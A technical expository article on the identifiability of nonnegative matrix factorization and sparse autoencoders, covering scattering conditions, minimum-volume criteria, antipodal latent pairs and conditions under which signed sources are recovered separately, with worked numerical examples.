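At t = 1/3 the cuts touch the circle and the boundary condition fails. Multiplying the codes by 3 gives the orderings of (2, 1, 0). If the six rows of W are the same orderings, we can subtract every entry of both matrices from 2. Each (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 2), so no entry is negative, and the product WH is unchanged. (The Q that does this has −1/3 on its diagonal and 2/3 everywhere else, and is its own inverse.) In the second factorization, the strongest and absent sources are swapped in every data point. This example has all the zeros that Gillis and Rajkó require, so those zeros are not sufficient for uniqueness with three sources.

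At t = 0.2 the same Q would turn the code (0.8, 0.2, 0) into (−0.13, 0.47, 0.67), which violates the nonnegativity constraint. If the rows of W are also scattered, the theorem guarantees that every other mixing Q violates the constraint too.

With two sources, the weaker condition is equivalent to the stronger one. The inequality for C becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ ‖x‖, and squaring both sides reduces it to x₁x₂ ≥ 0. C is then the entire nonnegative quadrant, which only codes that include each source on its own can generate.

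NMF as described here has no sparsity penalty, but the guarantee still depends on each source sometimes being zero. Gillis and Luce note that sufficiently scattered codes must have at least r−1 zeros for each source. A source that is always present, like the torso of the stick figure, cannot meet this condition, however much its amount varies.

### Minimum volume and signed atoms

For plain NMF, uniqueness requires scattered rows in W, so the atoms must contain zeros. This is unrealistic in many applications. In satellite imaging, for example, each atom is a material's spectrum, and most materials reflect some light at every wavelength. The requirement cannot be met when atoms have negative entries, as they do in semi-NMF.

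If the atoms can have either sign, requiring nonnegative codes is never enough to give a unique answer, because you can always push the atoms outwards. In the three-source example with t = 0.2, suppose we replace w₁ with (9w₁ − w₂ − w₃)/7 and change the other two atoms in the same way. The code (0.8, 0.2, 0) becomes (0.66, 0.24, 0.1), and the fit is still perfect, but the new atoms enclose about twice the volume of the old ones. This suggests choosing the factorization whose atoms fit most tightly around the data. Researchers in remote sensing had used this idea since the 1990s, before anyone proved that it works.

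Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved a general version. Among all exact factorizations with nonnegative codes, they choose the one with the smallest

det(WᵀW)

which is the square of the volume of the box that has the atoms as its edges. Shrinking all the atoms and enlarging the codes would make this as small as one likes, so they also fix the total amount of each source across the data at 1. Earlier proofs had required the entries of each data point's code to add up to 1, which is a real restriction. Fixing the total for each source costs nothing, because the scale of an atom is arbitrary anyway.

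They prove that this criterion recovers the true factors if H is sufficiently scattered and W has full column rank. W may have negative entries and needs no zeros. The proof uses half of the earlier argument. The rows of Q⁻¹ again satisfy ‖p_j‖ ≤ 1ᵀp_j, and the fixed totals make 1ᵀp_j equal to 1, so the determinant of Q⁻¹ is at most 1 in absolute value. Moving from the true atoms to WQ therefore cannot reduce the volume, and leaves it unchanged only if Q reorders the atoms.

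A dictionary has full column rank when no atom is a linear combination of the others, even with negative coefficients. Such a dictionary cannot have more atoms than the data has dimensions, but most SAE dictionaries have more.

The criterion can also be stated in terms of the codes. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) maximizes det(HHᵀ), which spreads the codes as widely as possible. Without noise this gives the same answer, because any Q that multiplies one determinant by some factor divides the other by the same factor. In the example above, the outward push moved the codes closer together and turned their zeros into positive numbers. Minimizing the volume reverses this, so it can restore zeros to the codes without an L0 or L1 penalty.

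### Recovering some atoms but not others

Even when a factorization is not unique, some of its atoms may be identifiable, meaning that they appear, up to scale, in every exact nonnegative factorization with the same number of atoms. Chemists have long been interested in this partial uniqueness because they may need the spectrum of only one compound in a mixture. Gillis and Rajkó turned the chemists' informal rules into theorems for plain NMF.

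An example of theirs has three data points with four coordinates each:

(2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2)

One exact factorization uses the data points as atoms, so each source occurs alone. Another uses the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2). The first data point is then the sum of the first two atoms, the second is twice the first atom plus the third, and the third is twice the second atom plus the third. The data don't determine whether the first data point is one source or two.

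Adding a fifth coordinate to the data points, with the values 0, 1 and 2, rules out the rival factorization. Its first two atoms must be zero in that coordinate, because they are nonnegative and sum to zero there. The other two data points each contain one unit of the third atom, so its fifth coordinate would have to be both 1 and 2. With the added coordinate, (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) has to be an atom in every factorization.

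The general theorem requires that the source occur alone in some data point and that the rows of W in which its atom is zero have rank r−1. In the example with five coordinates, these rows are (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have rank 2, as required for three sources. The example with four coordinates had only one such row. Once some atoms are certain, a further theorem helps identify the rest using only data points that cannot contain the certain ones.

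Gillis and Rajkó applied the first theorem to a collection of 9,394 documents with a vocabulary of 19,528 words. It showed that their factorization was unique for every number of topics from 1 to 100. But this uniqueness holds for the product of the computed factors, which only approximates the document matrix. The document matrix itself has rank at least 800, so it has no exact factorization with 100 or fewer topics.

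### Noise

The theorems so far assume that the factors reproduce the data exactly. At any noise level, however small, some data sets with sufficiently scattered codes have a minimum-volume solution that is far from the truth. The three-source example gives an idea of why. At t = 0.33, just under the limit, the Q that swaps strong and absent sources produces negative entries of only about −0.003. It also leaves the volume unchanged, so a little noise can make the rival factorization acceptable.

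Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, obtained a robustness guarantee by making the condition stricter. They replace √(r−1) in the definition of the round cone with a smaller number p, which widens the cone, and keep only the part with no negative entries. The codes must generate a cone that contains this larger region. At p = 1, the region is the whole nonnegative orthant, so the condition is the same as separability. As p approaches √(r−1), the condition approaches the original one.

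If each code sums to 1 and the noise in every data point is below a certain limit, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the square root of the noise level. When the codes are close to separable, the part of the error from noise is proportional to the noise level itself, so it is much smaller when noise is low. The limit on the noise falls steeply as the number of sources grows, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches √(r−1).

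For the codes in the three-source example, the smallest possible p is 1 at t = 0, 1.23 at t = 0.2 and 1.37 at t = 0.3, and it reaches √2 ≈ 1.41 at t = 1/3. The codes at t = 0.2 and t = 0.3 are both sufficiently scattered, but the noise permitted by the bound is about 19 times lower at t = 0.3. The bound describes the worst case, so actual recovery may be better.

### Checking whether codes are scattered

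Huang and colleagues showed that checking their condition is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every matrix. Gillis and Luce explain the difficulty by restating the condition as a search for the longest vector y whose entries add up to 1 and whose inner product with every code is nonnegative. They first run a quick test that the cone of the codes contains the rays where C touches the faces. If it does, the codes are sufficiently scattered when the longest vector has length 1 and only the standard unit vectors are that long. Finding the longest vector in a region with flat sides can require checking every corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with r.

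With three sources it is easy to do by hand. For the orderings of (1−t, t, 0), the corners of the region are the three unit vectors and the orderings of

(1−t, 1−t, −t) / (2−3t)

The latter have length 0.82 at t = 0.2, so the codes pass, but their length is 1.17 at t = 0.4, so the codes fail.

For larger cases, Gillis and Luce ran the search with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. On random codes with 10 sources and 100 data points, Gurobi took 6.3 seconds or less on average. With 20 sources and 200 data points, it hit the five-minute limit in every run where the codes had between 6 and 12 nonzero entries. Gillis and Luce also applied minimum-volume NMF to five hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel, using three to seven materials per image. The codes for three images passed, each within 15 seconds. The codes for one of the other two passed the quick test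 but failed the full one.

These codes came from the algorithm, because nobody knows the true ones. Passing the check means that the factors are the only minimum-volume answer for their product, which only approximates the original image. It does not mean that they are the true sources. For instance, if the true codes in the three-source example are the orderings of (0.6, 0.4, 0), which are not sufficiently scattered, there is an exact factorization with smaller volume. Its atoms are 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ − 0.2w₃ and the two others of the same form, which enclose 64% of the true volume. Its codes are the orderings of (0.75, 0.25, 0), which pass the check because 0.25 is below 1/3. Minimum-volume factorization would return only this answer, and all three atoms would be wrong.

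## Do these guarantees apply to sparse autoencoders?

The uniqueness theorems for NMF do not apply directly to SAEs, whose atoms can have negative entries and usually outnumber the dimensions of the activation. An SAE must also compute each code with a simple encoder, while the theorems concern the best possible factorization.

### Signed atoms leave the choice to sparsity

The outward push in the three-source example is one case of a general ambiguity. If X = WH is a semi-NMF, take any invertible matrix B with no negative entries. Then

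X = (WB⁻¹)(BH)

and BH has no negative entries either. The new atoms WB⁻¹ may have some, but semi-NMF permits them. The two factorizations agree, up to order and scale, only if B has a single nonzero entry in each row and column. With two or more atoms there are always other choices of B. The outward push used one with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else.

A sparsity penalty discourages all these mixtures. Each old atom is a sum of new atoms, weighted by the nonnegative entries of one column of B. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of these weighted atoms add up to at least the length of the old atom. If we rescale all atoms to unit length, the L1 norm of the new codes is therefore at least as large as before. L0 cannot fall either, because a latent that mixes several sources is active whenever any of them is present. In the three-source example, if the original atoms are perpendicular,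 the L1 norm of the code (0.8, 0.2, 0) rises from 1 to 1.30.

Some matrices with negative entries also keep the codes nonnegative, and can make them sparser than the true codes. Suppose the second source always occurs with an equal amount of the first, so that the true codes are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Replacing the second atom with w₁ + w₂ turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the sparsity penalty selects a wrong atom.

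The minimum-volume criterion of Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos cannot identify a sparse autoencoder's dictionary when atoms outnumber dimensions. In that case, W lacks full column rank, so det(WᵀW) is zero for every dictionary.

### A signed source removes the edges of the cone

Separability helps in NMF because a source that occurs alone marks an edge of the data's cone. Signed sources remove these edges. For example, suppose one source is either absent or present along (0, 1), and a signed source can be positive or negative along (1, 0). If the signed source sometimes occurs alone with each sign, the data's cone is the upper half-plane. The direction (0, 1) is no longer an edge, since it is the average of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which both lie in the cone.

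The same happens in any number of dimensions. If a cone contains both v and −v, every other vector u in it is the average of two vectors in the cone, u + v and u − v. So one signed source removes the edges for all the other sources too. A bias that shifts the signed source into a nonnegative range can restore the edges, but it reduces sparsity.

### Spark, coherence and antipodal pairs

Dictionary-learning theory derives uniqueness from sparsity, usually allowing codes to have negative entries. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, define the spark of a dictionary as the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k nonzero entries each. The difference between two such codes would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the dictionary would map it to zero,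 so 2k or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent.

This determines the codes when the dictionary is known. For learning the dictionary as well, Cohen and Gillis review an early theorem that requires k + 1 data points for every possible set of k atoms. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, that is about 10⁹⁸ data points. Their own theorems need far fewer but cover only dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions. Cohen and Gillis leave larger dictionaries and nonnegative codes to future work.

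The spark is hard to compute, so researchers often use mutual coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes both measures in the context of SAEs. If the coherence is μ and (2k − 1)μ is below 1, any 2k atoms are linearly independent, because their overlaps are too small for one atom to be a combination of the others. But 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.0325 (the Welch bound), so the coherence condition cannot cover codes with more than 15 nonzero entries, whether or not the entries can be negative.

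An antipodal pair makes both measures as bad as possible. If d₂ = −d₁, the two atoms add up to zero, so the spark is 2. Their inner product is −1, so the coherence is 1. The standard conditions then fail even for codes with one nonzero entry. This failure reflects a real ambiguity, since signed codes allow the same vector to be written as 3d₁ or −3d₂. For a nearly antipodal pair with an inner product of −0.95, the coherence condition covers only codes with one nonzero entry.

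### What nonnegative codes rescue

If codes must be nonnegative, −3d₂ is not allowed, which leaves 3d₁ and wasteful alternatives such as 4d₁ + d₂. Whenever a code uses both atoms of a pair, subtracting the smaller coefficient from both keeps the reconstruction the same and lowers both L0 and L1, so the sparsest codes never use both atoms.

Suppose an SAE splits every axis, so its 4,096 atoms form 2,048 antipodal pairs. Each code that uses at most one atom per pair corresponds to exactly one signed code over 2,048 atoms, with the same L0 and L1. If those 2,048 atoms have a spark above 2k, the nonnegative code is also unique. To apply the standard conditions, we therefore need to keep one atom from each pair and test the smaller dictionary. This also works when only some axes are split. It does not help with overlaps between different axes, which remain in the smaller dictionary.

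The next case shows a larger benefit of nonnegativity. Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, study signed codes and dictionaries with as many independent atoms as dimensions. Among all exact factorizations X = AS in which each row of S has an L1 of at most 1, they choose the one with the smallest |det A|. They do not require a low coherence, only that the codes be scattered widely enough. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, restate the condition as an inequality. If each row of the true S has an L1 of 1, then

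‖Sᵀv‖₁ ≥ ‖v‖₂ for every vector v

with equality only when v has at most one nonzero entry.

The proof resembles the one for NMF. Any alternative code matrix has the form VS, and each row v of V must satisfy ‖Sᵀv‖₁ ≤ 1. By the inequality, no row of V is longer than 1, so |det V| is at most 1. The alternative dictionary AV⁻¹ therefore cannot have a smaller volume than A.

Suppose two nonnegative sources each have 40% of their total amount in data points where they occur alone, and the other 60% in data points that contain equal amounts of both. Hu and Huang's criterion then gives the wrong answer. It ranks the atoms a₁ + a₂ and 0.8a₂ above the true atoms, a₁ and a₂, because they have 80% of the volume. Rebuilding a₁ from these atoms means subtracting a₂ from a₁ + a₂, which requires a negative weight. If codes must also be nonnegative, the theorem of Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos guarantees the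 true atoms, because with two sources it only requires that each sometimes occurs alone. Hu and Huang's criterion, which allows signed codes, fails whenever the share that occurs alone is below one half, while the nonnegative version works for any share above zero. If a source takes negative values, however, the nonnegativity constraint excludes the true codes.

Other results cover one feature of SAEs but not all of them. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, study when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 norm of the codes. With coherence μ, the codes can have on the order of 1/μ² nonzero entries. For μ = 0.1, this is on the order of 100, compared with 5 under the coherence condition above. Their codes are signed, but *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in L1-Minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* extends the analysis to nonnegative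 codes. Both papers assume as many linearly independent atoms as dimensions, which rules out antipodal pairs.

*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) allows more atoms than dimensions. It adds an L1 term to a different measure of volume, det(AAᵀ), and requires more widely scattered codes. Its theorem identifies the dictionary, but it identifies the codes only if minimizing L1 with the true dictionary would find them. Signed codes violate this requirement when the dictionary contains an antipodal pair, d₂ = −d₁, because a coefficient of c on d₁ and a coefficient of −c on d₂ produce the same vector with the same L1 norm.

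### Theorems about SAEs themselves

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE with no biases and no L1 penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They assume that the sources are independent and nonnegative, and that no two source directions have a positive inner product. As the probability that a source is zero approaches 1, the best SAE recovers every source. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are sources, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents.

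Both assumptions are more restrictive than they look. In n dimensions, at most 2n nonzero vectors can have no positive inner product between any pair, so the theorem covers at most 1,536 sources in 768 dimensions. The sparsity assumption effectively allows at most one source to be present at a time. If there are 4,096 sources and each is absent from 99% of tokens, about 41 are still present on an average token.

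Cui and colleagues show how recovery fails when several sources are present. In one example, the true amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two sources have opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No other decoder could do better, because the two opposite sources cancel to 0.2 in the activation. Antipodal atoms can therefore represent the two sides of one signed source, which never occur together, but not two independent sources that are present at the same time.

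Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow more sources than dimensions and let several sources be active at once. They also assume sparse, nonnegative codes, and argue that the opposite of a feature's direction would often mean a different or even contradictory concept. In their model, a signed source would therefore count as two features. Their training algorithm adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent is active. They prove that it recovers all features when the data follow their statistical model and meet further conditions. They apply an extension of the algorithm in the proof, called Group Bias Adaptation, to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

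Even when the solution is unique, training may not find it. Wang and colleagues prove that a loss which also fixes the order of the latents has only the true solution, provided that the codes are nonnegative and the spark exceeds twice the number of active sources. They place no restrictions on the encoder function. These conditions should hold in a simulation with 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions and five active sources. An ordinary SAE still reached an average cosine similarity of only 0.479 with the true atoms, compared with 0.814 for their ordered SAE. The ordinary SAE also had a higher reconstruction error, 0.0257 against 0.0073, so it had not found the best solution even in terms of reconstruction.

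*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* sets a different goal, which is that two training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, whether or not these match the true sources. Its theorem uses a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property. Take the latents active in either of two observed codes. For every z that uses only these latents, the dictionary D must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

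If this holds and the codes are varied enough, two SAEs with low reconstruction error have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. Formalizing the proof in the proof checker Lean showed that an assumption about this variety was too weak, so the final proof uses a stronger one.

A split axis violates the inequality even if its two latents are never active together. One input may activate "hot" and another "cold", so the condition must hold for a z whose entries for both latents are 1. That z reconstructs zero, so it satisfies the inequality only if δ is at least 1. The paper avoids this problem by using signed codes. But on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the paper's measure of overlap was 0.183 for both an ordinary TopK SAE and the signed version, so antipodal pairs are unlikely to be the main cause of overlap there.

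### The encoder gap

Ideal sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation. An SAE encoder takes only one step of such a search, as Zhu, Khalili and Zhu's derivation showed. That step computes each latent by comparing its weights with the activation, ignoring what the other latents already explain.

Another example from Cui and colleagues makes the difference visible. Three atoms lie at 120° to one another, and the true amounts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Because the three atoms add up to zero, the common amount of 0.3 disappears from the activation. The best nonnegative code for what remains is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly. Their SAE instead returns (0.3, 0, 0). Repeating the encoder's step on the remaining error gives

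(0.3, 0, 0) → (0.3, 0.15, 0) → (0.375, 0.15, 0) → (0.375, 0.1875, 0)

and approaches the best code. Cancellation therefore accounts for part of the loss, and stopping after one step accounts for the rest.

Training the encoder separately from the decoder cannot close this gap completely. The ideal code uses the first atom for every direction less than 120° away from it, a range of 240°. A ReLU latent is active on only one side of a straight boundary, so it cannot match that range, with or without a bias. Antipodal pairs give the worst possible spark and coherence, but a ReLU encoder can handle two perpendicular pairs easily because each atom's ideal range is exactly a half-plane.

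To measure the gap, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses simulated data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. It scores how well two training runs agree on which latents are active, where 1 means perfect agreement. One type of SAE scored 0.487 with its own encoder. The score was 0.913 when orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse-coding algorithm, computed the codes from the same dictionaries. Retraining the SAE with a five-step encoder raised its score to 0.997. All these codes were signed, so nonnegativity did not cause the gap.

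The results were less encouraging on real activations from Pythia-160M. The five-step encoder had a lower reconstruction error than the one-step encoder (0.148 versus 0.179), but agreement between runs was also lower (0.375 versus 0.526). Matching pursuit also gave less consistent codes than the one-step encoder, with an agreement of 0.472. The paper's tentative explanation is that training gets stuck in different solutions. A better encoder helps when the data have a sparse structure, but it does not by itself make the dictionary stable.

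### Semi-NMF without an encoder

Some researchers avoid the encoder by applying semi-NMF to model activations. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) does this for models that process both images and text. It adds an L1 penalty and finds the code for each new input by solving the nonnegative sparse-coding problem.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) decomposes the neuron activations in the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. The method alternates between fitting the atoms and fitting the codes. It keeps only the largest entries of each atom by absolute value, so that each feature is a small group of neurons. This imposes sparsity on the atoms, whereas an SAE imposes it on the codes.

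Their dictionaries have 100 to 400 atoms, far fewer than these layers have neurons, so full column rank is possible again. But the dictionaries are fitted to minimize reconstruction error, not volume, so the minimum-volume theorem does not apply. Mixing the atoms with a matrix B would usually fill in their zeros, so the zeros may help to select one solution, though no theorem covers this procedure.

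To test the features, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the inputs that activated it most, then write sentences with and without the described concept. More than 75% of the features matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it. The features did about as well on this test as those from large public SAEs, and better than those from SAEs with the same number of latents trained on the same data.

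The second test was steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations to push the model's text towards a concept. Semi-NMF features beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Shafran and colleagues tried each feature at seven strengths and in both directions, since a feature may suppress a concept, and kept the best result. A feature could therefore score well when subtracted, even though its weight in the decomposition is never negative.

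Semi-NMF and the SAEs in this comparison both use nonnegative codes, so the constraint cannot explain the difference in their results. The absence of an encoder or the sparse atoms might explain it. Showing what nonnegativity contributes would require a version with signed codes. The experiments also use fewer than 500 features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

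## When are several signed variables recovered one by one?

NMF theorems assume nonnegative sources, and most dictionary-learning theorems handle signed sources by allowing signed codes. An SAE, however, must represent signed sources with nonnegative codes. *Convex Efficient Coding* studies this case in a simpler network, the nonnegative affine autoencoder, and gives the exact condition under which every source gets its own latents.

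### An autoencoder without a ReLU

The data are x = As, where s holds the sources and the columns of A are their directions. The network computes

z = W_in x + b_in

x = W_out z + b_out, with z ≥ 0

Among all weights and biases that reconstruct the data perfectly, it uses those that minimize

mean ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is no ReLU to clip negative values, so each latent's bias has to keep it at or above zero on every data point. A larger bias costs more, so the best one is only just large enough. Every latent therefore has the form

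z = w·s̄ − min(w·s̄)

where s̄ is the vector of sources with their means subtracted, and the minimum runs over the data set. The latent's average square is the variance of w·s̄ plus the square of its bias.

If w involves only one source, the latent equals d(s − min s) for some scale d. As in the earlier example of a shifted source, it is zero at the source's lowest value rather than at neutral. The latent's orientation also depends on the data. For example, if a sentiment score reaches 3 below its mean but only 1 above it, flipping its sign allows a smaller bias, so the latent is largest for the most negative text.

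### Four corners or a cross

For example, temperature and size could be two signed sources with perpendicular unit directions. In one data set, the activations are the four points (±1, ±1), so both sources are extreme in every input. In another, they are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), so each input has one extreme source and one neutral source. The two sources are uncorrelated in both data sets.

Rotating a code with one latent per source by 45° gives a code whose latents follow (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The rotation changes neither the size of the weights nor the total variance, so which code is preferred depends only on the biases.

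When the data include all four corners, each separate latent needs a bias of 1. A rotated latent needs a bias of √2, because some inputs have both sources lowering it at once. The average activity penalty is 4 for the separate code and 6 for the rotated one.

On the cross, the separate latents still need a bias of 1, but the two sources never pull a rotated latent down together, so a bias of 0.71 is enough. The costs are now 3 and 2, and the rotated code wins:

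| Input | Sources | One latent per source | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| cold | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| large | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.41, 0) |
| small | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) |

Someone labelling the latents of the rotated code would call them "hot or large" and "hot or small", and would find no latent for "cold".

Whether this autoencoder recovers signed sources one by one depends on their joint range, and it mixes those that never occur together. This is a problem for interpretability because superposition works best when few concepts occur at the same time.

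### Tight scattering

The general condition compares the data with an ellipse. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked it out for orthonormal source directions, meaning perpendicular directions of length 1. They build a matrix F with

F_jj = (min s̄_j)²

F_jk = −cov(s_j, s_k) for j ≠ k

after flipping sources where necessary, so that no source reaches further below its mean than above it. F defines the set

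E = { y : yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 }

which is an ellipse (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) when F is positive definite. The sources are tightly scattered if

1. the convex hull of the centred sources, which is the set of all their weighted averages, contains E, and
2. the hull and E touch only along the coordinate axes.

*Convex Efficient Coding* proves that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are tightly scattered. Recovery means that each latent depends on at most one source and every source has at least one latent. The theorem also covers other source directions.

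Both data sets above have F equal to the identity matrix, so E is the unit circle. The square with corners (±1, ±1) contains the circle and touches it only on the axes. The cross's hull is a diamond whose sides pass within 0.71 of the centre, so they cut through the circle. The rotated code is the best one for the cross. In the rotated coordinates, the cross's four points are the corners of a smaller square, so the theorem applies to (s₁ ± s₂)/√2 as if they were the true sources.

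The eight points (±1, ±t) and (±t, ±1) lie between the two extremes. Their hull is an octagon whose slanted sides are (1 + t)/√2 from the centre. The autoencoder recovers the sources when t is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So when one source is at its extreme, the other has to reach more than about 41% of its own extreme in both directions.

Correlation matters much less. If the four corners occur at unequal frequencies that give temperature and size a correlation of 0.9, the ellipse becomes thin but still fits inside the square. Dorrell and colleagues prove that orthonormal sources are always recoverable if they are range independent, meaning that every pair reaches all four combinations of its extremes. This is because a latent that mixes such sources needs a bias equal to the sum of their separate biases, and the square of a sum of positive numbers exceeds the sum of their squares.

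The condition also has an algebraic form, which compares the cost of a mixed latent with the cost of separate ones. For every vector w,

(min w·s̄)² ≥ wᵀFw

with equality only along the axes. This version is safer, because the ellipse test can fail for sparse sources. Suppose two sources are each 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and are both 1 on 5%. Then F has 0.01 on its diagonal and −0.04 off it, so it is not positive definite and E is an unbounded hyperbola. Dorrell and colleagues take an unbounded E to mean that the sources must mix. But the inequality holds for every w, and all four combinations occur, so their own result on range independence guarantees recovery.

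The proof in *Convex Efficient Coding* starts from the best code that keeps the sources separate and tests whether any small change, including adding a new latent with very little activity, would lower the objective. No small change lowers it if and only if tight scattering holds. To rule out larger changes as well, the proof rewrites the problem in terms of the inner products between the codes of different data points. The problem is convex in that form, so a local minimum is also a global one.

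### Directions that are not perpendicular

For general source directions, the matrix becomes

F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sources and D is diagonal, with

D_jj² = (var(s_j) + (min s̄_j)² + λ((AᵀA)⁻¹)_jj) / (λ(AᵀA)_jj)

The diagonal of F is the same as before, but the ellipse now tilts according to the angles between the directions. The penalty on W_out causes this tilt. If two sources have similar directions, one latent that responds to both can partly reconstruct each.

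This can prevent recovery even when all four corners are present. Suppose the two directions have length 1 and a cosine of c. For small λ, the off-diagonal entry of F is about 2c, and the inequality fails when |c| > ½. So if the angle between the directions is less than 60° or more than 120°, the optimal code includes a latent that mixes temperature and size.

Oblique directions can also separate sources that would otherwise mix. Suppose each source occurs alone with either sign, and the only joint inputs are hot and small, or cold and large. That gives six points, (±1, 0), (0, ±1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With perpendicular directions the sources mix, because a latent that follows s₁ + s₂ needs only a small bias. If the directions point partly away from each other, with a cosine between −0.8 and −0.5, the weight penalty discourages that latent, and the autoencoder recovers both sources. *Convex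 Efficient Coding* confirms in numerical solutions that oblique directions can cause mixing in one data set and prevent it in another.

### Tests outside the theorem

Dorrell and colleagues checked the theory on a data set where removing a single point changes the optimal code from separate to mixed. They then tried networks that the theorem does not cover. In one task, a network with a ReLU hidden layer received an image with one lit pixel and output which of nine regions contained it, and which of nine positions within the region. When region and position were independent, the hidden units specialized in one or the other. Removing the extreme combinations of region and position made the units mix the two, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that preserved the full range disrupted this specialization less than removing the extreme combinations did.

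The specialization disappeared without the biological constraints. These included penalties on activity and weights as well as nonnegativity, so the experiment does not isolate nonnegativity's effect.

A recurrent network that had to track its position in a room and its displacement from a reward gave a sharper version of the result. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the rest it was at one of two fixed places. Position and reward became more correlated as the share of rooms with fixed places rose, but separate units encoded them until every room had fixed places.

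In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who knew of only two of the objects would conclude that the units for the third respond to a mixture of those two. Someone labeling latents could make the same mistake, because a latent that looks mixed may cleanly represent a source that nobody has measured.

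The outsized influence of rare inputs depends on perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues gave one corner of a square a probability of 0.01 and the other three 0.33 each. The sources stayed separate under a heavy penalty on reconstruction error, but under a lighter one the network mixed them and reconstructed the rare corner with some error. Real SAEs always leave some error, so they may represent signed sources that very rarely occur together as if they never did.

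### Why nonnegativity can fix the latents

Rotating the code does not change an L2 penalty, so with signed codes this autoencoder would have infinitely many equally good solutions, and the meaning of any single latent would be arbitrary. The best theoretical argument for nonnegativity is that it can remove this ambiguity.

Plumbley gave an early result of this kind, which *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) reviews and builds on. Suppose the sources are independent and nonnegative, and each takes values arbitrarily close to zero with positive probability. Rescaling the data so that its covariance is the identity matrix, without subtracting the mean, leaves only an unknown rotation of the sources (possibly with a reflection). Of these transformations, only those that reorder the sources keep every value nonnegative.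 The source directions may have negative entries.

*Convex Efficient Coding* drops the assumption of independence. Its theorem on unique tuning concerns a nonnegative code with mean μ, and asks which orthogonal matrices O keep the code nonnegative. Take any positive definite F with diagonal entries μ_j², and centre its ellipse on μ. If the hull of the codes contains this ellipse for at least one such F, and the same kind of touching condition holds, then O can only reorder the latents. The proof is short:

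- Let o be a row of O. If o·z is never negative on the codes, it is never negative on the ellipse inside their hull. Its lowest value there is o·μ − √(oᵀFo), so (o·μ)² ≥ oᵀFo.
- Adding this up over all rows gives ‖μ‖² on the left and the sum of F's diagonal on the right, which is also ‖μ‖². So every inequality is an equality.
- The touching condition then forces each row onto a coordinate axis.

In the paper's example, two latents that respond to well-separated ranges of a continuous variable satisfy the condition. When the ranges overlap, the condition fails, and a rotation produces a different nonnegative pair with the same inner products.

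A unique code can still be wrong. The rotated code for the cross consists of (1.41, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, 0), the corners of a square that touches both axes. The theorem applies, so every optimal network has the same two latents, "hot or large" and "hot or small". Different training runs would produce exactly the same latents, but neither latent would match a source.

### What a sparsity penalty changes

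The recovery theorem assumes more latents than sources, an L2 penalty on activity, and a matrix A with full column rank, which excludes superposition. For range-independent sources with orthonormal directions, Dorrell and colleagues extend the result to other powers of activity. For L1, however, they prove only that no mixed code has a lower penalty than the code that separates the sources, so some mixed codes may have the same penalty.

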